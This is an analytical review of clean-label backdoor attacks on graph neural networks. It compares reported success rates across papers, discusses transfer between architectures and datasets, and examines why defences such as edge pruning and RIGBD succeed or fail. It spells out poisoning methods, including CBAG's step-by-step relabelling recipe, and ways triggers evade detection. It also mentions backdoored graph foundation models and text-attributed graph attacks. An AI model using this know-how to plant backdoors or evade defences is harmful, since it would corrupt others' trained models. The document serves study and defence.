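The two direct comparisons suggest a much smaller loss in attack success than the figures from Zhang and colleagues do. Much of the disagreement is in the clean-label results, as the Cora figures show.

| Source | Labels | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | Explanation-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | false | 97.87% | 94.13% | 94.35% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | correct | – | 94.76% | 94.26% | – |
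| Xing and colleagues | correct | – | 89.0% | – | – |
| Xia and colleagues | unclear | 44.43% | 92.56% | – | 90.83% |
| Zhang and colleagues | correct | 32.45% | 68.32% | 59.55% | 29.13% |

The figure from Xing and colleagues is ChebNet's average over seven target classes. Xia and colleagues say their figures are averages over four GNNs. The other figures are for GCN.

Three groups tested UGBA with correct labels, and Zhang and colleagues found by far the lowest ASR. They also used the most hosts (100, compared with 10 for Yang and colleagues and about 6 for Xing and colleagues). But Xing and colleagues had only 140 labelled training nodes, 20 of them in the target class, so their roughly 6 hosts made up almost a third of those 20.

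The target class can matter even more than the budget. When Xing and colleagues ran UGBA with correct labels on Citeseer, its ASR against ChebNet ranged from 33.0% to 95.7%, depending on the class. Zhang and colleagues always targeted the first class in each dataset, but this probably doesn't explain their low result on Cora, because Xing and colleagues reached 91.3% with the class numbered first in Cora.

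The success rate of the explanation-based attack by Xu, Xue and Picek differs most between papers, at about 91% in one and 29% in another, but the two papers tested different triggers. Xia and colleagues wrote values into the features of existing nodes, as the original attack does in node classification. Zhang and colleagues used the explanation tool only to choose hosts, then attached a random subgraph. The two attacks share little besides a name, so the 62-point difference isn't evidence about the effect of labels.

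Xia and colleagues don't clearly say whether their baselines use false labels. They gave the explanation-based attack "the same experimental settings" as their own clean-label attack, which suggests that it also left the labels unchanged. On Pubmed, it reached 38.89% against GCN, less than the 47.22% of a clean-label baseline that writes random values into random nodes. Both attacks changed the same number of features in the same number of nodes, so it would be odd for the explanation-based attack to do worse if it also used false labels.

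The other baselines are inconclusive. GTA's 44.43% is close to Zhang and colleagues' clean-label result, while UGBA's 92.56% is close to Yang and colleagues' results with both clean and flipped labels.

The same attack can score differently even within one paper. Dai, Lin and colleagues ran the random subgraph attacks on Arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes in two experiments that they say used the same settings. SBA-Samp scored 75.5% in one and 61.0% in the other, and SBA-Gen scored 85.9% and 70.8%. GTA scored 94.8% in both. A difference of 15 points between two papers may therefore mean nothing, and averaging figures from different papers would mix the effect of the labels with the effects of budget, target class, data split and code.

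### Which attacks keep the labels?

Researchers also disagree about which attacks are clean-label. Meguro and colleagues list UGBA as a clean-label attack on node classification, but Dai, Lin and colleagues, who proposed UGBA, say that their attacker assigns the target label to the poisoned nodes.

The formula for UGBA may explain the confusion. Its training loss has one sum over the labelled nodes $V_L$, with their true labels, and a separate sum over the poisoned nodes $V_P$, with the target label $y_t$:

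$$\sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\left(f_\theta(v_i),\, y_i\right) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_t\right)$$

The attacker can poison nodes anywhere in the graph, including nodes without a label. For an unlabeled node, the attacker adds a label and leaves existing labels unchanged, but this still requires a way to put labels into the training set, which a clean-label attacker lacks.

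Papers also disagree about whether TRAP, an attack on graph classification from *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, Doan and colleagues, 2022), flips labels. TRAP uses a surrogate model's gradients to score each graph's edges and changes the best-scoring ones, so its trigger has no fixed pattern. Meguro and colleagues classify TRAP as label-flipping, as do Xia and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues call it clean-label in their description of the baselines, but in their comparison of threat models they list it among the attacks that alter labels.

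They are equally inconsistent about the explanation-based attack. Their comparison lists it as leaving labels unchanged, but elsewhere they count it among the attacks that had to be adapted to the clean-label setting.

### What each attacker needs

Zhang and colleagues compare the threat models of BA-Logic and 12 earlier attacks. None of the 13 attacks assumes any knowledge of the victim's defence.

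| Attacks | Edits existing nodes or edges | Alters labels | Injects a new trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, UGBA, DPGBA | no | yes | yes |
| TRAP | yes | yes | no |
| Explanation-based attack, CGBA, SCLBA, gradient-based attack (Meguro and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Random subgraph (Xu and Picek), ECGBA, BA-Logic | no | no | yes |
| SNTBA and LB, which attack the prediction of edges | yes | yes | yes |

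By this count, the attacks in the fourth row need the least access. The random-subgraph entry fits only Zhang and colleagues' adaptation to node classification. Xu and Picek's original attack on whole graphs replaces edges between existing nodes, so it belongs in the third row.

How hard it is to get access to labels depends on where they come from, although the table treats this access as a single assumption. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a platform that labels accounts itself, while Dai, Lin and colleagues consider a social network that collects labels from user reports. On such a network, an attacker can label an account as malicious by reporting it, and false labels may be easier to plant than triggers.

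An attacker who can't change labels can only poison nodes from one class. In tests by Dai, Lin and colleagues, GTA needed 2,400 poisoned nodes to reach a 94.8% success rate on Arxiv. If half of Arxiv's nodes are in the training set, an average class has only about 2,100 training nodes, so a clean-label attacker would usually run out of nodes to poison before reaching 2,400.

The effect of this limit depends on the trigger. It hardly restricts an attack that works with 10 hosts, as UGBA did in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it is a serious obstacle for random subgraphs on a large graph, which need a large poisoning budget even with false labels.

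### Changing only the labels

Dai and Sun consider the opposite kind of attacker, who can change labels but nothing else. Their example is a worker at an outside company that labels training data. The worker receives the graph and returns the labels, with no chance to add a trigger. Their attack, CBAG, instead uses a combination of features that already occurs in the graph:

1. Calculate how much each feature's average in the target class exceeds its average over all training nodes:
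$$x_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,\mathbb{1}[y_i = y_t] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$
Here $N$ is the number of training nodes and $m$ is the number in the target class. The features with the largest differences form the trigger.
2. Among the nodes of other classes, find those with the highest total for these features.
3. Change the labels of these nodes to the target class. The victim then trains on the unaltered graph.
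4. At test time, set the trigger features of a node to the largest value found in the graph.

Suppose the target class is "neural networks". The word "neuron" has an average of 0.8 in that class and 0.3 over all papers, a difference of 0.5. "Theorem" has an average of 0.3 in both, so its difference is 0. The attacker chooses "neuron" and looks for papers on other topics that contain it, such as genetics papers about nerve cells. If these papers kept their correct labels, the model would learn from them that "neuron" doesn't always mean neural networks. Relabelling them removes this evidence and strengthens the link between the word and the target class.

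Dai and Sun report an ASR of up to 99% in their abstract and up to 97% in their list of contributions, with fewer than 5% of the labels poisoned. The trigger raises the features most typical of the target class to their maximum, so, as with CGBA, it might also cause a clean model to predict that class.

They argue that a few wrong labels are hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes, which are common even in well-known benchmark datasets. The papers chosen for relabelling also share words with their new class, so someone checking the labels might take a genetics paper about neurons labelled "neural networks" for an honest error. A random genetics paper with that label would look stranger. But all the wrong labels assign the same class, which would rarely happen with ordinary mistakes.

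CBAG can relabel nodes from every class except the target, so the size of the target class doesn't limit its budget. But the attacker has to use features that already occur in the data and can't introduce a rare pattern. The attacker also has to edit a node at test time, so access to the labels alone isn't enough to use the backdoor.

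## How well do the attacks transfer across architectures and datasets?

An attacker who poisons public data rarely knows which model the victim will train on it. In published tests, clean-label attacks designed on one graph neural network usually work almost as well on another. The same methods have also mostly worked when researchers reran them on many datasets. But they normally build a new trigger for each dataset, and no one has published a clean-label test of whether a trigger made for one dataset works on another.

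### From GCN to other architectures

Zhang and colleagues designed their triggers on a two-layer GCN and tested them on three architectures. The table shows the ASR of BA-Logic and of UGBA-C, the strongest of the older attacks on Cora.

| Attack | Victim | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Logic | GCN | 98.52% | 96.75% | 99.98% | 98.04% |
| BA-Logic | GAT | 97.12% | 94.88% | 99.72% | 98.43% |
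| BA-Logic | GIN | 98.97% | 99.04% | 100% | 97.62% |
| UGBA-C | GCN | 68.32% | 71.24% | 66.49% | 69.71% |
| UGBA-C | GAT | 68.76% | 66.07% | 68.78% | 71.65% |
| UGBA-C | GIN | 67.75% | 68.69% | 68.97% | 71.01% |

Changing the victim model lowered BA-Logic's ASR by less than 2 points, and GIN was more vulnerable than GCN on three of the four datasets. Zhang and colleagues credit this transferability to BA-Logic's importance loss, which makes the trigger important to the prediction. But UGBA-C has no such mechanism and transfers nearly as well, with its ASR dropping by at most about 5 points. The importance loss seems to raise the ASR on every architecture rather than improve transfer between them.

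The three victims differ from the surrogate only in the type of layer. All have two layers with 32 hidden values and the same training settings. A deeper or much wider victim would be a harder test.

In a further experiment on Arxiv, each of six architectures served as both surrogate and victim. BA-Logic remained highly effective, though slightly less so against GraphSAGE and GraphSAINT, which both train on samples of the graph.

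Xia and colleagues also used a GCN surrogate for CGBA, their trained feature trigger. One of their victim models was GAE, a graph autoencoder, which normally learns node vectors by predicting which edges exist. The table gives CGBA's ASR first, then the ASR from writing random feature values into random nodes.

| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 98.89% / 61.67% | 98.89% / 40.56% | 96.67% / 47.22% |
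| GAT | 98.33% / 73.33% | 96.67% / 43.89% | 98.33% / 56.11% |
| GraphSAGE | 100% / 83.22% | 100% / 74.33% | 100% / 62.78% |
| GAE | 93.89% / 73.17% | 98.33% / 41.15% | 100% / 61.67% |

The largest loss is 5 points, for GAE on Cora. If the test covered only about 90 nodes, as the percentages suggest, this loss amounts to four or five nodes.

Some attacks use no surrogate model, so their triggers aren't tailored to one architecture. Sun and Dai, for example, put their rare node type into the training graphs, then trained GAT and GraphSAGE on them. With three trigger nodes and a 3% poisoning rate, the ASR was 98.99% to 100% across their five datasets. This shows that several architectures learn the same trigger, which matters to an attacker who can't see the victim's model.

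### Why sharing message passing helps

Most of these models combine a node's vector with those of its neighbours, so a trigger node's features reach its host. In the earlier ring of four papers, an attacker attaches paper T, which uses "neuron" 12 times, to paper A. With all weights set to 1, A's value in a GCN layer rises from 3 to about 6.6. In GIN, which adds the values without dividing, it rises from 9 to 21. If GraphSAGE averages all of A's neighbours, that average rises from 1.5 to 5.

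The architectures weight the signal differently, but each victim model trains on the poisoned data and can learn its own weights for the trigger. A backdoor should therefore transfer more easily than an adversarial example, which has to fool a model that was not trained on it.

But message passing alone doesn't guarantee transfer. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, which introduced TRAP, also tested GTA, with false labels, on a malware dataset called WinMal. GTA's ASR was 46% on GAT, 31% on GIN and 16% on GraphSAGE, while TRAP's was 72%, 61% and 61%. The exact figures fit fractions such as 6/13 and 5/31, so the test sets were probably tiny. Still, GTA's low results contrast with GTA-C's in node classification, where Zhang and colleagues found roughly the same ASR on all three victims.

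### Models that sample the graph

Large graphs often don't fit in GPU memory, so some models train on samples of the graph. GraphSAGE samples the neighbours of each node, GraphSAINT trains on small subgraphs, and FastGCN draws a fixed number of nodes for each layer. Zhang and colleagues tested BA-Logic on all three and found that sampling weakened the attack slightly, because a sample can leave out the trigger.

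Suppose a host has 20 clean neighbours and one trigger node, and the model samples 5 of the 21. The sample includes the trigger node only 24% of the time. If three trigger nodes attach directly to the host, the chance of sampling at least one rises to 54%. Sampling weakens the trigger much less when the host has only four clean neighbours, because a sample of five has room for all of them and a trigger node.

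FastGCN weakened the attack most. It draws nodes from the whole graph rather than from around each host, so it can easily include a host without its trigger. If a layer drew 400 nodes at random from the roughly 85,000 in Arxiv's training graph, it would include at least one of a given host's three trigger nodes only about 1.4% of the time. Among three versions of GraphSAINT, the random-walk version was the most vulnerable, because a walk can collect a whole trigger by following its edges.

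The overall loss is small, which is a little surprising. Enough triggers may reach the model over many rounds of training, or the triggers may partly work on a model that never learned them. Testing the same triggers on an unpoisoned sampling model would distinguish between these explanations.

GraphSAGE shows the opposite pattern for feature triggers. It was the easiest model to attack with CGBA on Cora and Citeseer and tied for easiest on Pubmed. It was also the easiest to attack on all three datasets with the random feature trigger, which doesn't depend on a surrogate. This is probably because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors, so neither sampling nor averaging can remove a trigger in the node's own features.

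Xing and colleagues found that their copied feature trigger did worse on GraphSAGE than on ChebNet and ARMAConv for three of four datasets. This doesn't test the explanation, because all three models give a node's own features separate weights. A comparison with GCN would test it, but they didn't include GCN.

### When the trigger consists of edges

Meguro and colleagues tested transfer between GCN and GIN in graph classification. The attacker calculates the edge changes on the victim's own model in the white-box test and on a model with the other architecture in the gray-box test.

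| Dataset | Victim | White-box ASR | Gray-box ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | GCN | 61.01% | 68.56% | +7.6 points |
| NCI1 | GIN | 68.51% | 73.44% | +4.9 points |
| PROTEINS | GCN | 60.80% | 67.03% | +6.2 points |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 71.25% | 66.82% | −4.4 points |
| DHFR | GCN | 60.65% | 54.43% | −6.2 points |
| DHFR | GIN | 68.94% | 72.99% | +4.1 points |
| MUTAG | GCN | 48.94% | 18.77% | −30.2 points |
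| MUTAG | GIN | 58.42% | 73.24% | +14.8 points |

The attack worked better without access to the victim's model in five of eight cases. Meguro and colleagues attribute this to graphs that the victim's model already misclassifies. Their counting rule should exclude such graphs if the clean model in that rule is the victim's, but they don't specify whether it is. The improvement can't come from a model other than the victim's giving better gradients in general.

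With the random trigger, the attacker's model affects only which graphs receive the trigger. Its ASR against GIN on DHFR still fell from 50.65% to 35.62% in the gray-box test. A change of up to 15 points may therefore come from graph selection alone, and only the 30-point fall on MUTAG is clearly larger.

The two models count edges differently, which could explain that fall. Extra edges change a node's value far more in GIN than in GCN, as happens with dense random triggers, so an attacker who designs the attack on GIN may choose edges that barely affect GCN. The effect should be strongest when nodes have few distinguishing features, because adding an edge then changes little besides the count.

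The results against GCN fit this pattern. The ASR fell on MUTAG and DHFR, where nodes have 7 and 3 features, and rose on NCI1 and PROTEINS, where they have 37 and 32. Four datasets are too few to confirm the pattern, and MUTAG has only about 25 test graphs outside the target class. Removing the node features from NCI1 and repeating the attack would be more informative.

### What changes from one dataset to the next

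A method can work on a new dataset only if its settings suit the graph. BA-Logic's importance margin, for example, has to grow with the number of neighbours, which averages about 14 on Arxiv but fewer than 5 on Pubmed. Zhang and colleagues chose the margin for each dataset by testing values on validation data, and they add that the largest gradient at the trigger nodes often serves as a guide. An attacker with enough of the data can tune the margin the same way on a surrogate, so the tuning takes time but doesn't prevent the attack.

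On Products, which has 2.4 million nodes, BA-Logic's ASR against a five-layer GCN was 87.07% with a GCN surrogate and 83.69% with a GraphSAGE surrogate. Both are well below the 98.04% on Arxiv, possibly for reasons other than graph size. The average node has about 50 neighbours, and the model combines information from up to five steps away instead of two, so far more clean nodes influence each prediction alongside the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained on batches of the graph and don't state how many hosts they poisoned.

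More classes don't necessarily make an attack harder, although fewer ordinary errors then count as successes. Zhang and colleagues describe Arxiv's 40 classes as a challenge and say that the older attacks do worse there. But against GCN, both UGBA-C and GTA-C scored higher on Arxiv than on Cora (69.71% versus 68.32% for UGBA-C, and 37.16% versus 32.45% for GTA-C).

The random subgraph's score fell from 18.22% on Cora to 0.01% on Arxiv, but it was also 0.00% on Flickr, which has seven classes, as Cora does. The share of the target class that the attacker poisons may matter more than the number of classes. The 100 hosts on Cora are about half of an average class in the training graph, while the 200 hosts on Flickr are about 8% of the target class, if its size is close to the 2,628 training nodes that Xing and colleagues list for it.

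The attacker's copy of the data may also differ from the victim's. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by hiding some features from the attacker while the victim trained on all of them. The ASR fell as they hid more features, and hiding features weakened the attack more than adding random noise to them. When they removed or corrupted labels in other tests, the attacker chose different hosts and the ASR stayed high, but the victim's clean accuracy fell considerably. Missing labels did less damage than wrong ones, perhaps because the surrogate learns a false pattern from a wrong label but nothing from a missing one.

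### Graphs whose neighbours often differ in class

Cora and Pubmed have high homophily, meaning a node's neighbours usually share its class. Zhang and colleagues also ran BA-Logic on four real graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes. Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages, Penn is a network of Facebook users at a university, and Genius is a network of users of a lyrics website. They attacked GCN and two models designed for such graphs.

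| Victim | Squirrel | Chameleon | Penn | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 99.07% | 99.03% | 96.34% | 98.17% |
| ACMGCN | 98.14% | 98.53% | 96.71% | 97.92% |
| LINKX | 98.79% | 98.43% | 95.32% | 93.71% |

ACMGCN learns how much weight to give each node's own features, the average of its neighbours' features, and the difference between the two. Like GCN, it lets a trigger node's features reach the host. BA-Logic's high success on both models suggests that it doesn't need neighbours to share a class, which agrees with its results on synthetic graphs.

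The results for LINKX are harder to explain. LINKX feeds a node's own features into one network and its list of neighbours into another, then combines the outputs. It doesn't pass messages, so a trigger node's features never enter the host's prediction. The trigger does change the host's list of neighbours, but LINKX would have no learned weight for a node added after training. Zhang and colleagues attribute transfer to message passing and don't explain how their trigger affects a model without it. Unless they adapted LINKX or the trigger, the results conflict with their explanation.

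Penn and Genius also have only two classes, so a trigger with no effect could still have a high attack success rate if the victim model often predicts the target class. A random trigger on the same graphs would show how much of the success rate comes from this tendency, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Whole graphs and missing edges

Zhang and colleagues attack graph classification by replacing some nodes of a target-class graph with a generated trigger. The importance loss compares the trigger nodes with all the other nodes in that graph, rather than with a host's neighbours. Replacing nodes requires more access than attaching new ones, so this version loses one of BA-Logic's practical advantages.

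With a GCN surrogate, the ASR averaged over GCN, GAT and GIN victims was 92.17% on MUTAG, 96.19% on NCI1 and 89.67% on PROTEINS. The MUTAG result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a useful classifier, because the backdoored models were only 61.32% accurate on clean graphs, while always predicting the larger class would give about 66%.

The NCI1 result is also uncertain. A second comparison in the same paper reports an ASR of 94.38% and a clean accuracy of 80.39% for BA-Logic, compared with 96.19% and 62.08% in the first. The figures for MUTAG and PROTEINS are identical in both comparisons, so a general change of settings is unlikely to explain the difference. In the second comparison, the attack adapted from video classification had a higher ASR on NCI1 than BA-Logic, at 95.17%.

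BA-Logic can also attack edge prediction, where a model decides whether two nodes should be connected, for example to recommend products in a shop. The attacker attaches a trigger to one of the two nodes, and the importance loss makes the trigger outweigh that node's clean neighbours. On CS, a network of computer scientists, its ASR was 95.13% with a clean accuracy of 79.65%. SNTBA, which uses a single trigger node, reached an ASR of 89.62% when it was not allowed to change which training edges exist.

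Zhang and colleagues trained a new generator and new victim models for each task, so these extensions show that the method can be adapted to other tasks, but not that a backdoor planted for one task still works in another.

### Language models and graph transformers

No one has published a test of a clean-label graph attack against graph transformers, which use attention to combine information across a graph, or on text-attributed graphs, whose nodes carry raw text that a language model turns into features. The closest evidence comes from label-flipping attacks.

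*Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* tests the TAGBD attack, which generates text for each poisoned node and either replaces the original text with it or adds it to the end. The attacker designs the text with a GCN. On Arxiv, the ASR against a graph transformer was 99.17% with replacement and 99.15% with added text, about the same as against a GCN (99.25% and 97.86%).

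The GCN attacked with replaced text has a clean accuracy of 86.35% in this experiment but 59.74% in the paper's main comparison, where an unpoisoned GCN scores 57.27%. Poisoning 1% of the unlabelled nodes shouldn't improve a model by 29 points, so the two experiments must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain. A clean model might also assign a node to the target class once all of the node's text is replaced, which would make transfer between architectures easy.

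How the victim model is trained may matter more than its architecture. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) reports that existing attacks are ineffective when the victim uses a different learning method from the one the attacker planned for. One such method is prompt learning, which adapts a pre-trained model by adding learned inputs. The paper's attack builds a varied collection of subgraph triggers to work across learning methods, but it assigns the target label to the poisoned nodes, so it is not a clean-label attack. The transfer tests of clean-label attacks change the architecture but keep ordinary supervised training.

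### Could one trigger work on an unseen dataset?

Most clean-label triggers can't be inserted into another dataset without changes. BA-Logic's generator for Cora takes 1,433 features per node, but Pubmed nodes have only 500. The same feature position may also represent unrelated words or node types in different datasets. Sun and Dai choose a new node type for each dataset, and Xing and colleagues copy values from a node in the graph they attack.

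A random subgraph is the exception, because it consists only of edges and fits into any collection of graphs, but Xu and Picek still set its size separately for each dataset. Reusing it unchanged would save the attacker only the work of designing another trigger. The attacker would still have to poison the new training set, because a model trained without the trigger has no backdoor.

Transfer matters more in practice for graph foundation models, which are trained once on large amounts of data and then used for many tasks. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes such a model with a backdoor in it. The attacker controls pre-training but knows nothing about the data users will later apply the model to, so the trigger has to work on unseen datasets.

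Prompt tuning limits a different attacker, who tries to add a backdoor after pre-training. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) explains that prompt tuning keeps the model's original weights fixed, which leaves fewer places to store a backdoor. The publisher of a foundation model does not face this limit, but also has far more power than a clean-label attacker, who can only add triggers to correctly labelled samples in someone else's training data.

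## What can detect or weaken an attack that label inspection misses?

A defender who finds nothing wrong with the labels can still look for other possible signs of an attack, such as linked nodes that are unusually dissimilar, an unusually dense patch in a graph, or a prediction that depends on a few strange nodes and changes when their edges are removed. Researchers designed most defences of this kind for label-flipping attacks. The results against clean-label attacks come mainly from papers that propose such attacks, and the researchers who wrote them had little reason to search for the best defence.

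### Dissimilar neighbours

Linked nodes usually have similar features, so an edge between two very different nodes is suspicious. Xia and colleagues tested two defences based on this idea against CGBA, their trained feature trigger. Prune deletes every edge between nodes whose similarity falls below a threshold. Isolate also disconnects both nodes from the rest of the graph. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence, with Prune and with Isolate.

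| Dataset | CGBA | GTA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.89% / 97.26% / 98.63% | 44.43% / 21.06% / 35.01% |
| Citeseer | 99.16% / 98.89% / 98.33% | 44.43% / 35.05% / 6.67% |
| Pubmed | 96.67% / 96.59% / 95.55% | 54.43% / 37.75% / 12.74% |

The defences weaken GTA, which isn't designed to make its trigger resemble the host, but lower CGBA's attack success rate (ASR) by at most 1.6 points. Xia and colleagues write that CGBA's ASR rose on Cora and Pubmed, but their table shows small falls. The confusion may come from the undefended figures for these two datasets, which match the results for GCN alone, while the other figures are averages over four models.

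Xia and colleagues attribute the attack's resistance to edge pruning to the part of their training objective that keeps poisoned nodes similar to their neighbours. But deleting edges could do little to stop this attack, because the trigger is in the node's own features. Isolating a node may even help the attacker, because it leaves no neighbours to dilute those features. Xia and colleagues don't report the pruning threshold or the clean accuracy under either defence, so we can't tell how aggressively they pruned.

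### Dense patches and impossible molecules

A search for dense subgraphs should easily find the random trigger of Xu and Picek, which is far denser than a real molecule. It would miss the SCLBA trigger, which changes the type of a few nodes but no edges. Sun and Dai present this as an advantage over structural triggers.

For molecules, checking chemical rules could catch more. Standard chemistry software can flag a carbon atom with six bonds, which a dense random trigger often produces, or a bromine atom with two, which SCLBA can produce. The edge changes of Meguro and colleagues can also break these rules. An attacker could use only triggers that keep the molecule valid, but would then have fewer to choose from. Social networks have no comparable rules.

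In node classification, a defender can instead remove edges from nodes with unusually many neighbours. Zhang and colleagues tried this against BA-Logic on Arxiv. Their harshest version removed three edges from each of the 10% of nodes with the most neighbours. About 89% of the trigger's edges survived, the ASR was still 94.75%, and clean accuracy fell from 65.82% to 56.03%. BA-Logic chooses hosts that a model is uncertain about, regardless of how many neighbours they have, so this defence mostly removes harmless edges.

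### What a prediction depends on

If a backdoor makes a few edges decide the prediction, an explanation tool should pick them out. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) turns this into a score:

$$\text{ES} = \text{fid}_+ - \text{fid}_-$$

Here $\text{fid}_+$ measures how much the prediction changes when the defender removes the explanation's edges, and $\text{fid}_-$ measures how much it changes when the defender keeps only those edges. Suppose a model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.30 without the explanation's edges and to 0.90 with only those edges, so the score is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. A high score means that a small part of the graph is both necessary and nearly sufficient for the prediction, as one would expect of a trigger.

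*Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022) proposed a defence that uses such scores. Meguro and colleagues tested it against their own attack, which fits edge changes to each graph. The defender calculates the score of every test graph and flags those that score higher than every clean graph. In most cases this detected fewer than 20% of the triggered graphs. It detected more in the white-box attack on MUTAG with GCN, perhaps because MUTAG's small graphs need only a few trigger edges, which concentrates the importance on them. The test even favoured the defender, who knew how many edges the trigger had.

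But the threshold is very strict. NCI1 has about 822 test graphs, and one clean graph with a very high score can hide every triggered graph that scores below it. A defender willing to inspect a few false alarms could lower the threshold and might detect far more triggered graphs. Meguro and colleagues don't report results for other thresholds, so their test doesn't show how well the score separates clean graphs from triggered ones.

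Explanations may be more useful against BA-Logic, because GNNExplainer ranks most of the attack's triggers as highly important. *E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that repeatedly prunes edges by importance score, because malicious and harmless edges score very differently. Zhang and colleagues tested neither this defence nor the explanation score.

### Existing defences against BA-Logic

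Zhang and colleagues tested four other defences. GCN-Prune deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard keeps such edges but gives them less weight. RobustGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector and gives less weight to nodes with a high variance. RIGBD removes edges and looks for nodes whose predictions change. The table shows the ASR on Arxiv.

| Defence | BA-Logic | UGBA-C | DPGBA-C | ECGBA |
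|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 98.04% | 69.71% | 58.96% | 25.56% |
| GCN-Prune | 96.75% | 62.31% | 17.43% | 13.57% |
| RobustGCN | 97.03% | 44.46% | 29.65% | 14.24% |
| GNNGuard | 95.37% | 40.08% | 43.77% | 0.51% |
| RIGBD | 93.23% | 0.19% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

On Cora, Pubmed and Flickr, BA-Logic's ASR also stayed above 93% under all four defences. Pruning could be expected to have little effect, because BA-Logic trains its triggers to resemble the nodes they are attached to. Pruning also had little effect on UGBA-C, which does the same, but it removed most of DPGBA-C's success.

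GNNGuard's results are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues argue that it attends to BA-Logic's triggers because they are important to the prediction, but GNNGuard weights edges by similarity. Similarity alone doesn't seem to explain the results either, because UGBA-C's triggers also resemble their hosts, and that attack lost almost 30 points against GNNGuard.

The comparison leaves out outlier detection, which doesn't need labels. It trains a model to reconstruct ordinary nodes, then removes any nodes the model reconstructs badly. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RIGBD, reports that on Cora, with false labels, outlier detection reduced UGBA's ASR from 98.76% to 0.03%, but DPGBA's only from 97.72% to 94.33%. BA-Logic uses UGBA's concealment rule rather than DPGBA's, so outlier detection might work well against it,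 at least until an attacker adds a constraint like DPGBA's.

### How RIGBD works

RIGBD has four steps:

1. Train a model on the poisoned graph. Its layers leave out the self-links, so a node's own features don't count directly towards its prediction.
2. Delete each edge with probability 0.5, predict every node again, and repeat this 20 times with fresh deletions. Each node's score is
$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \text{KL}\left(p_i,\, p_i^k\right)$$
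where $p_i$ is the original prediction and $p_i^k$ the one in round $k$. The KL divergence is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. Sort the labelled nodes by score. Take the label of the top node as the target class, go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flag everything above them. If the labels run 3, 3, 3, 5, 3, 3, 2, 6, the target class is 3 and RIGBD flags the first six nodes.
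4. Train a new model that fits the other nodes as usual but gives the flagged nodes $V_s$ as low a probability of the target class as possible:
$$\sum_{v_i \in V_s} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} + \sum_{v_j \in V_L \setminus V_s} \ell\left(f(v_j),\, y_j\right)$$

Against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA with false labels, RIGBD lowered the ASR to at most 0.34% on all six datasets, with little effect on clean accuracy. It doesn't have to find every host. In one test on Arxiv, Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran only two rounds of edge deletion, deleting 10% of the edges each time. RIGBD then found 17.4% of the hosts, about the share whose trigger edge would disappear at least once (19%), yet the ASR was only 1.86%. When they removed the flagged hosts from the data instead of using step 4, the ASR was around 80%. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from teaching the new model to resist the trigger.

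### Why does RIGBD fail against BA-Logic?

Zhang and colleagues explain that removing the trigger in a label-flipping attack sharply changes the host's prediction, because the host returns to its original class. In a clean-label attack, the host already belongs to the target class and stays there without the trigger.

In an example with two classes, a trigger with one edge disappears about five times in ten rounds. The table shows the resulting score for three kinds of host.

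| Host | Target-class probability with trigger | Without trigger | KL per deletion | Score over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relabelled, from another class | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2.91 | 14.6 |
| correct label, typical | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| correct label, uncertain | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 4.3 |

For comparison, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured an average score of 12.70 for relabelled hosts on Cora and 0.51 to 0.66 for clean nodes with one to three neighbours. As Zhang and colleagues argue, a typical clean-label host could therefore be hard to tell from a clean node.

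But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because UGBA-C's hosts also have correct labels and RIGBD still reduced its ASR to 0.19%. By this reasoning, BA-Logic should be easier to detect than UGBA-C. It chooses uncertain hosts, like the one in the last row, and trains its triggers to outweigh the clean neighbours, so deleting a trigger should change the prediction more. A mistake in running RIGBD is also unlikely, since Enyan Dai is an author of both papers.

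BA-Logic may need fewer hosts than UGBA-C. If RIGBD missed 20 of the 100 hosts on Cora, those 20 could still support a strong backdoor, since BA-Logic reached an ASR of 87.13% with 20 hosts and no defence, compared with 51.26% for UGBA-C. This could explain part of the difference, but not why UGBA-C's ASR fell almost to zero.

The triggers may also work on a model trained without them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a control that clean-label papers usually omit, training a GCN on Cora without poisoned nodes. DPGBA's triggers still had an ASR of 34.72%, compared with 14.29% for random guessing among seven classes. On Arxiv, the figures were 5.4% and 2.5%. The effect could be larger for BA-Logic, because its generator learns to move nodes of every class to the target class. Finding all the hosts would not remove this effect. But BA-Logic's ASR depends heavily on the number of hosts, so the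 effect probably doesn't account for all of its 93%.

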